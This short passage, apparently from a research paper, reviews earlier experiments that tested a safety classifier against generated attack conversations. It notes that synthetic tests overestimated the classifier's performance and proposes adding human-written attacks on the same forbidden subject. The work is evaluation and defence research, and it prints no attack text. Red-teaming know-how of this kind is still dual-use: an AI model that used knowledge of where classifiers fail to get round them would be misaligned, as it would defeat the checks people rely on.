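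Existing experiments contain parts of this design. Alfano and colleagues changed the model and the style of request in separate tests. Checkervarty removed one kind of conversation at a time from each generator's data, but the published tables combine the generators, and none of the kinds is a method of attack. Checkervarty's synthetic test overestimated the classifier's performance even on kinds of conversation missing from training. The most useful addition to the design would therefore be a third column of attacks written by people, covering the same families and the same forbidden subject.
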